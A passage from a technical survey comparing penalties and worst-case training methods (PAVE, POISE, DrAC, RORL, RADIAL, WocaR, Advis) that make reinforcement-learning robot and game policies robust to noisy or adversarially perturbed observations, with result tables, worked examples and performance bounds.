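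On the walker with TD3, the two gradient terms without the safeguard reduced the jitter score from 1.99 to 1.50, but the return also fell from 4,834 to 4,648. Adding the safeguard lowered jitter to 1.27 and raised the return to 5,563. The safeguard also made the theory apply more widely. The bound M/μ assumes that Q curves downwards in every direction, which was true in only 14 to 47 per cent of visited states for ordinary critics on five of the six tasks. With PAVE, it was true in 64 to 100 per cent.

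Lee, Kwak and colleagues also report that their walker kept almost the same return under random noise of up to 0.1 times each reading's spread. But the ordinary TD3 walker lost only about 3 per cent of its return as the noise increased from 0.01 to 0.1, so the test was too easy to show a difference between the two.

### Penalising what an outdated action costs

PAVE penalises the change in slope and the lack of curvature separately, so it gives the same gradient penalty to a change that moves the preferred torque by 0.05 and to one that moves it by 0.5. *POISE* (2026) combines the two quantities. If the robot keeps its old torque after the state has changed, the critic's estimate of what it loses is approximately

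½ · u²/b.

With u = 0.1, this loss is 0.0025 when b = 2 and 0.025 when b = 0.2. The penalty is proportional to the loss. It uses both the actual next state and a random reflection of it, in which some readings move in the opposite direction. Since real critics also have dips and flat stretches, the method replaces b with its absolute value and doesn't let it fall below a tenth of the critic's average curvature.

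Every method was retrained with TD3 five times on each of six tasks. On average, POISE reduced the jitter score by a factor of 5.9, PAVE by 2.2, and CAPS, Grad-CAPS and ASAP by less than 2. The table gives the return and then the jitter score for the three walking and hopping robots.

| Method | Hopper | Walker | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 alone | 3,595 / 2.65 | 4,596 / 1.82 | 4,856 / 2.16 |
| CAPS | 2,822 / 1.71 | 5,259 / 1.85 | 4,912 / 1.92 |
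| Grad-CAPS | 3,164 / 1.27 | 5,049 / 1.34 | 5,500 / 1.79 |
| ASAP | 2,685 / 1.81 | 4,834 / 1.54 | 4,744 / 2.11 |
| PAVE | 2,840 / 1.04 | 5,501 / 1.49 | 5,583 / 1.77 |
| POISE | 3,208 / 0.56 | 4,503 / 0.36 | 5,559 / 0.73 |

With POISE, the return fell 11 per cent on Hopper and rose 14 per cent on Ant. These figures use a penalty weight chosen for each task on the test runs themselves. With one weight for all tasks, chosen on separate runs, the average reduction in jitter was slightly larger, at 6.2-fold, but Hopper's return fell to 2,672, 26 per cent below TD3 alone. With SAC, whose actions were already smoother on most tasks, POISE reduced jitter 2.3-fold.

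All five penalties lowered Hopper's mean return here, but CAPS and PAVE both raised it in the experiments of Lee, Kwak and colleagues. Part of the disagreement comes from the baselines, since TD3 alone scored 3,056 in their tests and 3,595 in these. Five training runs are too few to tell whether smoothing helps or hurts on a robot that falls so easily.

An ablation suggests that POISE reduces jitter largely by sharpening the critic's peaks. When the penalty could reduce the change in slope but not alter the curvature, jitter stayed close to the level of TD3 alone. The predicted shift of the preferred action also matches the robot's actual change of action less closely than the derivation implies. Across 150 critics trained with the other methods, the two had a rank correlation of 0.60, slightly lower than the 0.64 between the plain change in slope and the actual change of action.

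The stress tests in *POISE* go a little beyond random noise. When every action lasted for four steps instead of one, POISE lost 42 per cent of its return on Hopper and 34 per cent on the walker, while the other methods lost between 81 and 100 per cent. When the readings arrived one step late, POISE gained 2 per cent on Hopper and lost 24 per cent on the walker, while the others lost 31 to 57 per cent on Hopper and 11 to 43 per cent on the walker. A late reading is a kind of false reading, so the Hopper result is encouraging, but the delay was not chosen to do the most harm.

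A smoother critic would probably make the critic attack stronger, so an agent trained with PAVE or POISE might look less robust than plain TD3 under that attack even if its actor were safer. Robust Sarsa would give a fairer comparison because it doesn't use the agent's own critic.

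## Penalties at states outside the training data

The penalties described so far compare states that lie close together or follow one another, so they constrain the actor only near the states it visits in training. Suppose the pole-balancing actor trains only at tilts between −0.5 and 0.5, with ε = 0.1. The SA penalty depends only on the torques it applies at tilts between −0.6 and 0.6. Two actors that apply the same torques in this range have the same penalty, even if one pushes the pole back at a tilt of 1 and the other pushes it over.

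Even smoothness everywhere would only loosely constrain the policy's actions far from the training data. If a torque can change by at most 0.05 when a reading changes by 0.05, a torque of 0 at a familiar state can still become 1 or −1 at a state one unit away.

When a reading is false, it makes sense to want the same action because the robot is still in the true state s. A robot that really is in an unfamiliar state may need a different action, so penalising a change of action there requires some other reason to expect the old action to be right.

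### Images that should lead to the same action

One such reason is that two observations differ only in ways that don't matter for the task. Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, applied this idea to agents that play video games from images. Their method, DrAC (data-regularised actor-critic), alters each image s with a transformation f, such as a crop or a change of colours. It then computes one penalty for the actor and one for the critic:

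G_π = KL( π(·|s) ‖ π(·|f(s)) ) and G_V = ( V(s) − V(f(s)) )².

The algorithm multiplies their sum by a penalty weight and subtracts the result from PPO's objective. The penalty is justified if f changes neither the right action nor the value.

An earlier method, RAD, uses the altered images in PPO's objective. This distorts the ratio ρ, because its numerator comes from the altered image and its denominator from the original. If the actor gives an action a probability of 0.5 on the original image and 0.1 on the altered one, ρ is 0.2 before any update, when it should be 1. If the action also has a negative advantage, PPO's clipping removes its gradient, as if training had already made the action less likely. DrAC avoids this by using the altered images only in the penalties.

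Raileanu and colleagues tested both methods on Procgen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels. The agents trained on 200 levels of each game and then played levels from the full range. The table gives mean scores over ten training runs, with PPO's score set to 100. Except in the last row, each game uses the transformation that works best for it.

| Method | Training levels | Full range of levels |
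|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 | 100 |
| RAD | 109 | 131 |
| DrAC | 120 | 138 |
| DrAC, actor penalty only | 118 | 127 |
| DrAC, critic penalty only | 108 | 115 |
| DrAC, transformation chosen at random | 100 | 103 |

DrAC also raised the score on the training levels, so enforcing consistency did not lower average return here. Its lead over RAD on the full range of levels was smaller than the standard deviation of about 10. The difference was clearer in three games where both methods turned the images grey or passed them through a random filter. In those games, RAD scored far below PPO, while DrAC matched or beat PPO.

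Most of the benefit disappears when the transformation is random, and it's hard to guess which one a game needs. Ninja and Jumper look alike, but random colour changes worked best in one and random filters in the other. Raileanu and colleagues therefore let the algorithm choose. Before update t, it picks the transformation with the highest value of

Q(f) + c·√( log t / N(f) ),

where Q(f) is the average return after recent updates with f, N(f) is the number of times the algorithm has used f, and c controls how much it experiments. This scored 119 on the training levels and 140 on the full range, about as well as using the best transformation throughout.

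Mirroring an image violates the assumption that the same action is right in both the original and perturbed states. It swaps the rewards for moving left and right, but the penalty still pushes the actor to choose the same action for both images. The penalty can reach zero only if the actor ignores which side things are on.

Even a suitable transformation produces only partial consistency. When Raileanu and colleagues replaced the background of a level with one from another game, the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the old and new action distributions was 0.25 for PPO and 0.16 for DrAC. (This is a symmetric measure that is zero for identical distributions.)

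Images can be transformed in more ways than joint angles and velocities can without changing the correct action. For example, swapping the readings of the walker's two legs should swap their torques, so it would be wrong to penalise the policy for changing the torques.

### Unfamiliar states near a fixed dataset

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from recorded transitions. If the critic overestimates an action that is missing from the recordings, the actor learns to choose it, and no new experience corrects the mistake. Smoothing the critic can make the overestimation worse. Suppose some recorded walkers tilt by 0.95 radians and still recover. A smooth critic will give nearly the same value to slightly larger tilts, even though the episode ends at 1 radian.

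Yang, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *RORL*, therefore combined smoothing with a loss that lowers uncertain values. They train ten critics and add to each one's loss the term

max over ŝ in B(s) of (1 − τ)·max(δ, 0)² + τ·min(δ, 0)², with δ = Q(ŝ, a) − Q(s, a),

where a is the recorded action. With τ = 0.2, a rise in value at ŝ costs four times as much as an equal fall, because overestimates do more harm.

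The other new loss draws a random ŝ from B(s) and an action â from the current policy at ŝ, then moves each critic towards

Q(ŝ, â) − u(ŝ, â),

where u is the standard deviation of the ten estimates. If they have a standard deviation of 5, the target is 5 points below the current value. If they almost agree, it hardly changes. The actor maximises the lowest of the ten estimates, minus a consistency penalty like the one in SR²L.

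The action for s is still right if ŝ is a false reading of s, but it may be wrong if the robot has really reached ŝ. The lowered value discourages the actor from going there, but provides no guidance on what to do once the robot is there. The penalty also works only if the critics disagree, and ten networks trained on the same recordings can share an error.

The theory has a similar weak point. In linear MDPs, where rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features φ(s, a), Yang and colleagues bound how far the learned policy falls short of the best one. The bound adds up uncertainties of the form

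β·√( φᵀΛ⁻¹φ ),

where the matrix Λ grows as data accumulate. Smoothing enlarges Λ and so tightens the bound, because the calculation treats the equality of Q(ŝ, a) and Q(s, a) as if it were extra data. The proof then drops an error term by assuming that the two values really are almost equal. Near a fall they may not be, and the method would be more confident than its recordings justify.

RORL averaged 85.7 on 15 standard datasets from HalfCheetah, Hopper and the walker, where an expert scores about 100. The best earlier method averaged 82.9, and ten critics without the new losses averaged 50.8. Yang and colleagues trained these RORL policies with ε between 0.001 and 0.01. They trained separate policies for the tests under attack, with ε between 0.01 and 0.07, so the 85.7 average doesn't apply to the policies they attacked.

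Under attack, the policies kept more of their return than those trained with two earlier methods at budgets up to 0.3, but none of the attackers was learned. Yang and colleagues also removed one loss at a time on the walker. The loss that lowers uncertain values mattered most, the actor's consistency penalty mattered mainly at budgets above 0.2, and smoothing the critics mattered least.

Smoothing may have a weak effect partly because RORL replaces the maximum over B(s) with the worst of only 10 or 20 random states. For a torque that responds equally to all 17 of the walker's readings, the worst of 20 typically produces only about 30 per cent of the largest possible shift. All of these "unfamiliar" states also differ from a recorded state by at most a few hundredths of each reading's ordinary spread, so a deep crouch that no recording contains is far outside the range they cover.

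### Two nearby distributions of states

Shen and colleagues proposed a way to reach more distant states when they introduced SR²L. Let ρ be the distribution of the robot's true states and ρ′ the distribution of the states it observes. The penalty is

max over ρ′ with F(ρ, ρ′) ≤ ε of E[ D( π(s), π(s′) ) ], with s from ρ and s′ from ρ′,

where F measures how far apart the two distributions are. They give the formula but test only the version with a small ball around each state.

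The choice of F determines which states the penalty can reach. If F is the Wasserstein distance, it measures the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. A budget of 0.05 then allows one state in a hundred to move by 5 if the rest stay where they are. This would suit a sensor that is usually accurate but occasionally fails badly. If F is KL(ρ′ ‖ ρ), ρ′ can't include any state that ρ excludes, because the divergence would be infinite, so the penalty could only reweight visited states.

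The formula also needs a rule for pairing s with s′. Suppose a torque is 0.5 in half of the visited states and −0.5 in the rest. If s and s′ are drawn independently, the average squared difference is 0.5 even when ρ′ equals ρ, so the penalty pushes the actor towards a constant torque. Pairing each true state with the reading that replaces it would avoid this. The same action is then right for both because the robot hasn't moved, as in the SA penalty. If the robot really is 5 units away, nothing in the method makes the old action suitable.

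### A limit that covers every state

A Lipschitz limit on the whole network needs no reference states. This is attractive in behaviour cloning, which trains a network to copy an expert's recorded actions and so never shows it the states that follow a mistake. Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization*, give each layer a trainable stretching factor. To limit their product, which bounds the network's Lipschitz constant, they add to the loss the term

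λ · max( product − L, 0 ),

so there is no penalty while the bound stays below a limit L that the user chooses.

They recorded 100 episodes from an expert on each task and compared their method with plain cloning and with cloning plus the SR²L penalty. The table gives the return with correct readings, then the lowest return under random noise, Robust Sarsa and a network trained to change the action as much as possible. The perturbation budget is 0.10 for CartPole, a pole-balancing task, and 0.03 for the other tasks.

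| Task | Plain cloning | With SR²L penalty | With Lipschitz limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,340 / 889 | 3,182 / 873 | 3,330 / 1,094 |
| Walker | 4,378 / 1,394 | 4,418 / 1,379 | 4,370 / 2,268 |
| Humanoid | 5,399 / 2,348 | 5,449 / 2,430 | 5,313 / 3,548 |
| CartPole | 483 / 186 | 440 / 177 | 473 / 207 |

The Lipschitz limit raised the return under attack in every task and lowered the return with correct readings by at most about 2 per cent. The SR²L penalty hardly helped, possibly because it smooths the actor only near the expert's states, which an attacked robot soon leaves, but poor tuning could have the same effect. The attacker that produced the lowest score on all three robots maximises the change in action, which is close to what the Lipschitz limit restricts. Robust Sarsa lowered the walker's score by almost nothing, so a stronger attacker that aims at return might well find lower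 scores.

Wu and colleagues found that a very loose limit L gave the same behaviour as plain cloning. A very tight limit kept the return steady under attack but lowered it when the readings were correct, because the network could no longer copy the expert accurately. The walker's limit was 30, so at a budget of 0.03 each torque could still change by 0.9 on a scale from −1 to 1. This guarantee is too loose to explain the robustness in the table.

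They also derive a bound on the performance gap for deterministic actors, where total variation is of little use. The bound is αLε, with

α = [ L_r + γ·R_max·L_P/(1−γ) ] / (1−γ).

Here R_max is the largest reward, L_r limits how quickly the reward changes with the state and action, and L_P limits how quickly the distribution of the next state changes with them, measured in total variation. The derivation avoids the difficulty with the actor by assuming that L_P is finite, but the simulated walker has no finite L_P. Its state and torques fully determine its next state, so any change of torque that alters the next state, however small, gives a total variation of 1.

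### From simulation to real robots

A real robot has noisy sensors and a body that differs from the simulated one, and it soon reaches states that the simulator never produced. Smooth control probably also helps indirectly, since rapid changes of command cause motor behaviour that simulators model poorly. The tests below involve these ordinary mismatches and include no attacker.

Mysore and colleagues trained ten drone controllers in simulation for each version of CAPS, then flew them. The table compares these with a conventional feedback controller (PID) and the best controller from Neuroflight, an earlier project that used PPO with an elaborate reward. The error is the average difference between the drone's rotation rate and the rate the pilot commanded.

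| Controller | Error in flight (degrees per second) | Current (amps) | Jitter in simulation | Jitter in flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 5.0 | 8.1 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Neuroflight | 5.2 | 22.9 | 3.23 | 4.30 |
| Temporal term only | 7.8 | 7.6 | 0.06 | 1.10 |
| Spatial term only | 14.9 | 4.6 | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| CAPS | 9.3 | 4.9 | 0.02 | 0.16 |

Controllers trained with CAPS used 79 per cent less current than Neuroflight's but followed the pilot's commands less accurately. All ten CAPS controllers were fit to fly, compared with only a handful of Neuroflight's. The CAPS controllers were also trained with a simpler reward. The flight results don't include a controller trained with that reward but without the penalty, so they don't isolate the effect of CAPS.

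The comparison between the two terms is cleaner. With the temporal term alone, jitter was about 20 times higher in flight than in simulation, and seven times higher than with CAPS. This is evidence against using only a temporal penalty, which Ahn and colleagues proposed based on simulations. However, adding the spatial term made tracking error slightly higher, even though it made flight smoother.

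Kobayashi and Yamanaka tested L2C2-v2 on a Unitree Go2, a dog-sized four-legged robot. They trained one policy without a penalty, one with the simplified L2C2 that other groups use, and one with L2C2-v2, each for 20,000 iterations in simulation. The real robot then followed six commands: move forwards, backwards, left and right, and turn left and right. Each command lasted 1.5 seconds, followed by a half-second pause.

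Over ten trials, L2C2-v2 followed the commands about as accurately as the policy without a penalty, while using lower joint speeds and torques, doing less mechanical work and landing more softly. Earlier in training, after 8,000 iterations, L2C2-v2 had tracked commands less accurately and the robot's body had tilted, so the penalty seems to have slowed learning. The simplified L2C2 ended up worse than no penalty on nearly every measure. In a video demonstration without pauses and with doubled sideways speed, the robot fell without a penalty and stayed up with L2C2-v2. These results are encouraging, but ten trials of the same policy don't measure variation between training runs.

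For a robot that someone pushes, the same action can be the wrong one. He and Nakamura (2026), in *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*, worked with the Unitree G1, a humanoid whose actor outputs target joint angles. A motor controller pulls each joint towards its target like a spring of stiffness K_p. The joint's effective stiffness is

K = K_p · (1 − αJ),

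where J is the rate at which the actor's output changes with the joint angle and α converts that output into an angle. An actor that doesn't react has J = 0 and leaves the joint at stiffness K_p. To yield to a push, it must move the target along with the joint. With α = 0.25 and J = 2, the stiffness halves. He and Nakamura therefore penalise effective stiffness above a chosen limit, using a matrix version of this formula for all the joints together.

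In a test on the real robot, He and Nakamura dropped a 2.5-kilogram weight tied to its hand by a rope. The hand settled in 1.2 seconds with the penalty and 2.4 without it. When the robot stepped on soft pads, the penalty also reduced the typical rotation rate of its body from 0.47 to 0.25. However, the baseline was weaker than usual because they had removed its reward penalty for jitter and cut other smoothness terms to a tenth.

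## Penalties that account for how much a changed action costs

Most consistency penalties depend only on how much an action changes, although a small change can do more harm than a large one. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on a PPO walker, the attack designed to cause the worst action did far more damage than the one that maximised the change in action. Three later methods, RADIAL, WocaR and Advis, therefore add a term to PPO's loss that estimates the damage.

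### Equal changes with unequal costs

*Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with two routes home, one of which passes close to a bomb. Both routes are safe when the readings are correct, but under attack, a slight change of direction on the route near the bomb is enough to end the journey.

To compare the methods with numbers, suppose one path home crosses a field and a shorter one runs along a cliff. False readings matter at only one point on each path, where the actor goes straight on with probability 0.8 and swerves with probability 0.2. The worst reading in B(s) changes these probabilities to 0.4 and 0.6. Swerving loses the actor 0.1 points in the field and 10 on the cliff. The table gives the return for each path, ignoring discounting.

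| Path | Going straight | Swerving | Average with correct readings | Average under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field | 20 | 19.9 | 19.98 | 19.94 |
| Cliff | 24 | 14 | 22 | 18 |

The agent loses 0.04 points to the attack in the field and 4 points on the cliff, a hundred times as many. But the action probabilities shift by the same amount in both places, with a total variation of 0.4 and a KL divergence of 0.33, so the SA penalty is also the same. Training therefore discourages the shift as strongly in the field as on the cliff.

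### RADIAL: the worst reachable probabilities

Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, proposed RADIAL, which computes PPO's loss a second time as if an attacker had chosen the probabilities. In the ratio ρ that multiplies each advantage A, RADIAL replaces the action's new probability with

- the lowest that any report in B(s) can produce, if A is positive or zero;
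- the highest that any report in B(s) can produce, if A is negative.

Training then minimises a weighted average of the ordinary loss and this worst-case loss. For the simulated robots, the two losses have equal weights. The robot still collects its episodes with correct readings.

On the cliff, the average return is 22, so going straight has an advantage of 2 and swerving has one of −8. With the worst reachable probabilities, the average advantage is

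0.4 · 2 + 0.6 · (−8) = −4.

The same calculation gives −0.04 in the field. RADIAL's loss therefore matches the damage at both points, and its gradient is a hundred times larger on the cliff. PPO's clipping doesn't affect this, because it only limits how much the objective can gain from a change in probability, and both changes here lower the objective.

For a robot's Gaussian actor, RADIAL uses interval bound propagation to find a range for each mean torque. If the action had a positive advantage, it uses the mean in that range furthest from the action, and if the advantage was negative, it uses the nearest. Suppose the mean is 0 with a range from −0.1 to 0.1, σ is 0.2, and the robot applied a torque of 0.2. With a positive advantage, the worst mean is −0.1, and the torque's probability density falls to 0.54 times its original value. With a negative advantage, the worst mean is 0.1, and the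 density rises to 1.45 times its original value.

This construction has a weakness when the advantage estimates are noisy. Suppose a torque makes no difference to the return, but its estimated advantage is 1 or −1 equally often by chance. In ordinary PPO, these errors cancel. With the range above, RADIAL multiplies the positive estimates by 0.62 on average and the negative ones by 1.40, which gives a loss of 0.39 even though no false reading can lower the return. For continuous torques, RADIAL therefore behaves partly like a plain consistency penalty.

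Oikarinen and colleagues used a different loss for agents that choose among a few discrete actions. If a network estimates a separate Q for each action, interval bounds show how high or low each estimate could go under attack. For the chosen action a and each alternative y with a lower Q, the penalty is

G · max( 0, Q_high(y) − Q_low(a) + G/2 ), with G = Q(s, a) − Q(s, y).

The second factor is positive if the two ranges overlap or nearly do, so that a false reading might make y look better than a. The factor G keeps the penalty for overlap close to zero when the two actions are about equally good. On the Atari game RoadRunner, with pixel changes three times as large as in training, this version scored 39,560, compared with 20,170 for the SA penalty. This version can't be used for a robot's actor, because the actor has no separate output for each possible torque.

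Oikarinen and colleagues tested the robots mainly with the MAD attack. The table gives the nominal return, then the return under MAD at the budget used in training.

| Robot | PPO | SA penalty | RADIAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, ε = 0.075 | 3,635 / 1,283 | 3,776 / 3,264 | 5,252 / 4,475 |
| Hopper, ε = 0.075 | 2,741 / 1,524 | 3,585 / 3,165 | 3,738 / 3,252 |
| HalfCheetah, ε = 0.15 | 5,566 / 1,484 | 4,175 / 4,173 | 4,724 / 4,009 |

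RADIAL was clearly ahead on the walker and took about two-thirds of the training time of SA-PPO with convex relaxation. On HalfCheetah, its return fell more under attack than it did with the SA penalty, and at half the budget ordinary PPO still outscored both, with 5,179 points.

As with the SA penalty, MAD is a weak test here. Oikarinen and colleagues also tried an attack that uses a learned model of the robot's movement to push it as far as possible from its intended path over three steps. The scores were close to those under MAD, but this attack doesn't try to lower the return either. Neither test shows how RADIAL would do against an attacker that looks for the harmful actions RADIAL's loss is meant to prevent.

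### WocaR: the worst reachable next action

RADIAL's advantages come from unattacked episodes, so they measure how much return one wrong action loses when every later reading is correct. This is misleading at the fork between the two paths home. The cliff path has the higher advantage there because it returns 22 points on average with correct readings, compared with 19.98 for the field, but under attack the field is better by almost two points. RADIAL would train the actor to be steadier on the cliff but wouldn't by itself discourage it from going there.

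Liang and colleagues' method, WocaR (worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning), trains a second critic to estimate the return when an attacker interferes at every later step. For each recorded transition (s, a, r, s′), it moves Q_wc(s, a) towards

y = r + γ · min over reachable â of Q_wc(s′, â).

The reachable actions are those the actor would choose in s′ for some report in B(s′). An ordinary critic's target differs only in using the value of the action the actor would choose with correct readings, instead of the minimum over the reachable actions.

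The worst-case value can be learned without running an attacker in the simulator. A false reading changes the robot's action but not how the robot responds to that action, so ordinary transitions contain the necessary information about the world. The actor's weights determine which actions a false reading can cause. Liang and colleagues prove that repeating the update converges to the true worst-case value if each update is computed exactly, because each round reduces the largest error to at most γ times its previous size.

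In practice the critic is approximate. WocaR uses convex relaxation to find ranges for the reachable actions, and ranges that are too wide make the estimate too pessimistic. It then searches these ranges with 50 gradient steps, which may miss the lowest value and make the estimate too optimistic. The critic also has to estimate the value of torques the robot may never have tried in that posture.

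The actor's loss gains the term

−E[ Σ π(a|s) · Q_wc(s, a) ],

which favours actions that still lead to a good return under attack. At the fork, Q_wc is 19.9 for the field and 14 for the cliff. It is lower than the average returns in the table because WocaR plans for the finished policy, which always takes its most probable action, and a false reading can make that action a swerve. The ordinary return favours the cliff by 2.02 points and the second critic favours the field by 5.9, so the actor changes to the field once the new term has a weight above about 0.34. The change costs two points when the readings are correct. WocaR can therefore alter where the robot goes, as well as how steadily it acts once it is there.

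WocaR also keeps the SA penalty but multiplies it in each state by

w(s) = max over a of Q(s, a) − min over a of Q(s, a),

the difference between the best and worst actions. This is 0.1 in the field and 10 on the cliff, so the weighted penalties are 0.033 and 3.3. In the video game Pong, the weight was high when the ball was close to the agent's paddle and low when the choice of action hardly mattered.

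The weight w(s) may be less informative for a walking robot. It depends on the worst of all possible torques, including those that no report in B(s) could produce. A full torque in the wrong direction can probably topple the walker in almost any posture, so w(s) may be large in nearly every state. Taking the difference over only the actions that reports in B(s) can produce would measure the danger from an attack more directly.

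In the original experiments on the walker, WocaR had a 20 per cent higher return under the strongest attack than PA-ATLA, which trains the agent against a learned attacker. WocaR also needed about half as many simulated steps and half the time. PA-ATLA's walker hopped on one leg, which may be a habit that works only against that attacker, while WocaR's lowered its body. On the Atari game BankHeist, WocaR scored 754 under the strongest attack, compared with 489 for the SA penalty and 102 for ordinary training. However, its nominal return was 7 per cent below that of ordinary training.

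It is less clear which part of WocaR produced these gains. Liang and colleagues reported that removing the state weight lowered HalfCheetah's return under attack, but Andam and colleagues found in 2026 that existing code didn't implement the weight at all. The original code also computed the reachable actions with a budget of 0.01 on every robot, although the usual test budgets are 5 to 15 times larger. The second critic was then planning for a much weaker attacker than the one the robot faced. (RADIAL's code also departs from its published formula, by taking the minimum over more terms, but the extra terms shouldn't change the result.)

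### Advis: reweighted episodes

WocaR's extra critic takes time to train and can be wrong. Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), in *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL*, present a later method that accounts for an attacked agent's uncertainty about which state it is in. Their adversarial counterfactual error (ACoE) depends on a belief about which true states the agent could be in, given its observation. Training reduces a cumulative version of this error while also raising the return. This method needs even more networks than WocaR. According to Andam and colleagues, it requires one extra network to estimate the error and another to predict rewards in neighbouring states.

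Belaire and colleagues tested ACoE with PPO on simulated robots, under attacks that included MAD and PA-AD, and reported that it compared well with RADIAL and WocaR. Andam and colleagues left ACoE out of their comparison because it hadn't converged after two million steps, the limit for every method. This suggests that ACoE learns slowly or is hard to tune, but it doesn't show how robust a fully trained agent would be.

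Andam and colleagues' own method, published in September 2026, needs no extra network. Advis, short for adversarial importance sampling, estimates the return under attack by giving more weight to ordinary episodes that an attack would make more likely. It takes the worst reachable probabilities π^wc from RADIAL and computes a weight for each recorded episode:

W = [π^wc(a₀|s₀)/π_old(a₀|s₀)] · [π^wc(a₁|s₁)/π_old(a₁|s₁)] · …

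The average of W times the episode's return is an estimate of J(π^wc). On the cliff path, 80 per cent of episodes go straight, return 24 and get a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The other 20 per cent swerve, return 14 and get a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3. The estimate is

0.8 · 0.5 · 24 + 0.2 · 3 · 14 = 18,

which is exactly the average return under attack. For the field it is 19.94.

The training loss can use this estimate, Ĵ, in three ways: −Ĵ raises the return under attack, (J − Ĵ)² penalises any difference from the nominal return J, and max(0, J − Ĵ) penalises only a drop. The drop is 4 points on the cliff path and 0.04 on the field path. RADIAL gives the same figures because each path has only one decision. Over several successive decisions, RADIAL adds up the effects of isolated mistakes, while Advis multiplies the weights and so includes combinations of mistakes.

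#### Why long episodes are a problem

Multiplying the weights across steps soon makes the estimate unreliable. Suppose every step is like the decision on the cliff, with a weight of 0.5 four times in five and 3 otherwise. The product averages 1 for any number of steps, but its average square is 2 after one step and doubles with each further step. After ten steps the average square is 1,024, so even with 1,000 episodes the average weight would have a standard error of about 1. The walker's episodes last up to 1,000 steps. Nearly all would have a weight close to zero, and a rare one would have a weight large enough to dominate the estimate.

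The logarithm of the weight falls by an average of 0.33 per step, which is the KL divergence between the unattacked and attacked actions. An actor that changes its actions less therefore gives Advis more reliable estimates, and is also harder to attack. Andam and colleagues therefore raise the budget ε slowly from zero, so that the weights start close to 1 and the actor has time to become steadier.

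They also change the estimator. The per-decision version multiplies each reward only by the weights of the steps up to that point, since later actions can't affect an earlier reward. The weighted version divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes. Suppose there are only two episodes on the cliff, one straight and one swerving. The ordinary estimate is (0.5 · 24 + 3 · 14)/2 = 27, which is more than any episode can return. Dividing by the total weight of 3.5 gives 15.4, which is still wrong but within the range of possible returns. The weighted estimate is biased in small samples, but the bias disappears as the number of episodes grows.

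Advis computes the weights over short windows of consecutive steps and can cap extreme values. A short window lowers the variance but also removes some of the long-term effects the method was meant to capture. One option is to carry the weight over from the previous window without passing gradients back through it.

In the experiments, the weighted estimators generally produced more robust agents than the per-decision one, and a combination of the two varied least. None of the three losses was best on every robot, so the choice of loss also needs tuning.

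The weighted estimators may have done better partly because they reduce another error. RADIAL chooses a separate worst mean for each recorded action, so a Gaussian actor's probabilities need not add up to one. For six torques like the harmless one above, with purely random advantages, the weight of a single step would average 3.8 instead of one. Dividing by the sum of the weights removes much of this excess.

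Even a precise estimate would not be the true worst-case return. Advis uses ordinary advantages to identify bad actions, so it doesn't model an attacker that sets up a fall several steps ahead. It also only reweights recorded episodes, so the estimate can't include a kind of fall that no recorded walker had.

#### Results

Andam and colleagues ran all their learned attackers against the best agent from each method. The table compares Advis with the SA penalty, first on nominal return and then on return under the strongest attack.

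| Robot | SA penalty | Advis |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,903 / 3,796 | 4,781 / 4,111 |
| Hopper | 3,555 / 1,129 | 2,600 / 1,569 |
| Walker | 6,129 / 401 | 4,627 / 2,155 |

Advis had the highest return under the strongest attack on all three robots, ahead of RADIAL, WocaR and two methods that train against learned attackers, though it led RADIAL by only 83 points on HalfCheetah. It was more robust than the SA penalty, but its nominal return was 27 per cent lower on Hopper and 25 per cent lower on the walker. Part of this difference may arise because Andam and colleagues chose each agent mainly for its return under attack.

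Advis's advantage over the SA penalty shrank when the attacker's budget exceeded the one used in training. Against Robust Sarsa on Hopper, Advis scored 2,006 and the SA penalty 1,366 at a budget of 0.05, but at 0.1 they scored 1,116 and 1,079. On the walker at 0.1, Advis still led by 910 to 107, although neither score is good. With A3C, an older actor-critic algorithm, Advis scored 2,170 against Robust Sarsa on the walker and the SA penalty scored 714, while on Hopper the two were practically equal.

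Advis also trained faster on HalfCheetah than the SA penalty and WocaR. With similar batch sizes, Advis took 1.67 hours, the SA penalty 2.19 and WocaR 2.49, while ordinary PPO took 1.18.

### Bounds that combine the penalties

Several groups had noticed that RADIAL and WocaR become more robust when combined with the SA penalty. In their paper on the unified bounds, Andam and colleagues tried to explain this by deriving bounds on the performance gap that contain both kinds of term.

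The bound for RADIAL starts from the exact expression for the gap, −E[A(s, a)]/(1−γ), which averages over the attacked policy's states and actions. Training has no attacked episodes, so the states have to come from ordinary ones. Replacing them introduces an error, which is at most the largest advantage times the drift between the two sets of states. With Achiam and colleagues' bound on the drift, the result is

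J(π) − J(π^wc) ≤ −E[A(s, a)]/(1−γ) + [2γ·max|A|/(1−γ)²] · E[D_TV],

where the states are now those of the unattacked policy and the actions those of the attacked one. The first term is RADIAL's loss without clipping. It measures what the attacked actions cost in postures that the robot normally visits. The second is the SA penalty, which limits how far the attack can take the robot from those postures. RADIAL alone does nothing about this drift, and the SA penalty alone ignores the cost of each action, so there is a good reason to use both.

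Accounting for the return lost when an action changes doesn't always make the bound tighter. In the earlier example where an attacker swaps an action worth 1 point for one worth 0.99 at every step, the true gap is 1, the SA bound is 20,000 and the new bound is 199. For the walker that can't get up after a fall, with a total variation of 0.0001, the true gap is 1.98. The SA bound is 2, but the new bound is 398, because the fatal action has an advantage of −200 and the second term is proportional to the largest absolute advantage.

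The new bound is guaranteed to be at least as tight as the old one if no advantage exceeds the largest reward from a single step. That condition is unlikely to hold for a robot that can fall, since one bad torque can make it miss hundreds of later rewards. The bound is therefore more useful for showing what each term does than for predicting how much a combination will help.

For WocaR, Andam and colleagues derive

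J(π) − J(π^wc) ≤ −E[A_wc(s, a)]/(1−γ) + 2α · E[D_TV],

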